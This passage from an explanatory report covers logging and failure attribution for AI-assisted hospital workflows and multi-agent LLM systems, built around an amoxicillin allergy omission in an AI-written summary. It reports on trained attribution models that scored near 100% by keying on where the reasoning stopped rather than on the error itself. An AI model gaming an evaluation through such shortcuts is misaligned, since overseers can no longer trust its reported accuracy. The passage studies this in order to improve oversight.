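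| The version of each program, its instructions and its settings | Whether other patients' summaries have the same fault |
| What each person had on the screen, and what they opened | Whether the physician saw the letter or only a link to it |
| When each person opened and closed the case | Whether there was time to read it |
| Every change or rejection, with the reason | Whether somebody raised a doubt and what became of it |

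Storing the output matters because a language model may write a different summary the second time. A record of each check should also identify what the person or program checked. Otherwise, it might show that someone approved the summary without showing which draft. Jarmak's design ties every verdict to the versions of the work and the checking software, and to the environment in which the software ran.

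Logs also need an entry when the AI finds nothing. In *MDEF-AI*, a conceptual paper without new data, Karraz and Shahin (2026) describe what happens when software fails to mark a tumour and the radiologist, reassured, misses it as well. The incident report records a human oversight but doesn't mention the AI, because the AI marked nothing. A log entry such as "ran at 10:42, no findings" would show what the software had reported to the radiologist.

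Karraz and Shahin also argue that having people judge first can't protect against such misses, because without an alert nothing prompts them to judge. That is true only if the rule requires the radiologist to record her own reading just for the scans the software flags. If she records one for every scan, the rule also covers the scans the software doesn't flag, and the log shows what she thought before she saw the software's result.

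Nobody can read a case carefully in 1.2 seconds, but a review of normal length doesn't prove careful reading either, as the circuit-board experiment suggests. If the hospital asked for a reason at every step, staff would enter a lot of copied phrases, so it should ask only when someone changes, rejects or overrides something. The records also contain sensitive information about patients and staff, which is a reason to restrict who can read them. The EU AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is short, since a lawsuit may come years later.

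### Finding the faulty step automatically

A long chain of AI steps can produce more records than anyone has time to read. Researchers have therefore tried to have language models find the faulty step, a task they call failure attribution. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected records of failed tasks from 127 systems in which several AI agents work together. People marked the decisive error in each, defined as

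the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success

The best method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases but the right step in only 14.2%. Identifying the agent is easier because, as *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) notes, one agent may act many times in the same task.

Newer methods do better on the same collection. The method in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) starts from the visible failure and traces back through the steps that supplied its information. It then works forward, marking where an error entered, which steps passed it on and whether any step corrected it. Finally, a language model judges which of up to four candidate steps, if corrected, would have saved the task.

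Liao and colleagues report gains of 3.45 and 4.40 percentage points over the previous best results in finding the faulty step. But the collection is small, with 58 records in one part and 126 in the other according to *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026), so the gains amount to about two records in the first and five or six in the second. The last stage also relies on a model's assessment, and nobody reruns the task with the step corrected to check it.

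Some much higher scores come from tests with planted errors and deserve suspicion. Xu and Gao trained two small models to find the faulty step in the 311 runs mentioned earlier, and the models scored between 99.7% and 100%. In nearly all of these runs, the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the planted error. When the researchers added ordinary reasoning to the later steps, the models' accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points, because they had learned to find where the reasoning stopped rather than to recognise a mistake.

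As a simple safeguard, *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) subtracts from a method's score the score of the best blind rule, such as always naming the first, middle or last step. This catches methods that only guess by position, but it wouldn't have exposed Xu and Gao's trained models, because the reasoning didn't always stop at the same position.

The most realistic test uses long tasks in which agents made their own mistakes. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) had people mark the first mistake in each failed run, then asked six leading models to find it. The best model found it in 26.8% of software-engineering runs and 32.3% of computer-use runs. Newer models may do better. A small model the researchers trained on records of such runs was more accurate than the large ones.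 The paper is a preprint with some analyses still missing.

Allowing an error of three steps in either direction raised the best scores to about half. In runs that average around 30 steps, an estimate that close helps a person decide where to start reading. It would not help in the hospital, where the workflow has only a handful of steps and someone can compare each step's input with its output.

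Two other findings by Rahman and colleagues show the limits of any such tool. In 84% of the failed software and computer-use runs, the last step looked correct, so a reviewer who read only that step would have had no warning. In about 43% of the failed runs, no single step was the turning point because the failure built up gradually. Asking for the faulty step in these runs may still produce a confident answer, even though no correct one exists.

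### The step that erred and the steps that let it pass

Even a perfect tool of this kind would answer only half of the hospital's question. By Zhang and colleagues' definition, the decisive error in the amoxicillin case is the summary, because it is the earliest step whose correction would have protected the man. The physician could also have protected him by asking about allergies, but her step is not the decisive error because it came later.

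Some collections of planted errors exclude runs in which a later check caught the error. *ReCast* (2026) describes one of the largest, with 12,326 failed runs, which was built by planting an error in a successful run and keeping the run only if it then failed. The runs in which a check caught the error are the most valuable to a hospital because they show which checks work.

Investigators should therefore first establish where the error entered. Then, for every later step, they should determine whether the person or program had the evidence and time to notice the error, whether checking for it was part of their task, and whether an objection would have stopped the treatment.

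| Step | Part in the error | Could it have caught the omission? |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising software | The error entered here | Only with a built-in comparison against the letter |
| Flagging software | None | No, because it handles only images |
| Radiologist | None | Hardly, because she had no letter and was looking for pneumonia |
| Physician | Acted on the summary | Yes, by asking the man or opening the letter |

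The answers lead to different repairs. Correcting the software prevents this omission, while a better check can also catch omissions that nobody has foreseen. The table also has no row for a nurse comparing the summary with the letter, because that check didn't exist when the man arrived. A tool that searches the record for a faulty step therefore can't detect that this check was missing.

A single case also can't show whether the physician was unusually careless. The hospital can find out by giving 30 of her colleagues the same kind of incomplete summary for an invented patient. If two of them prescribe amoxicillin, she probably fell short of the usual standard. If 20 do, the hospital should change the screen before it does anything about her.
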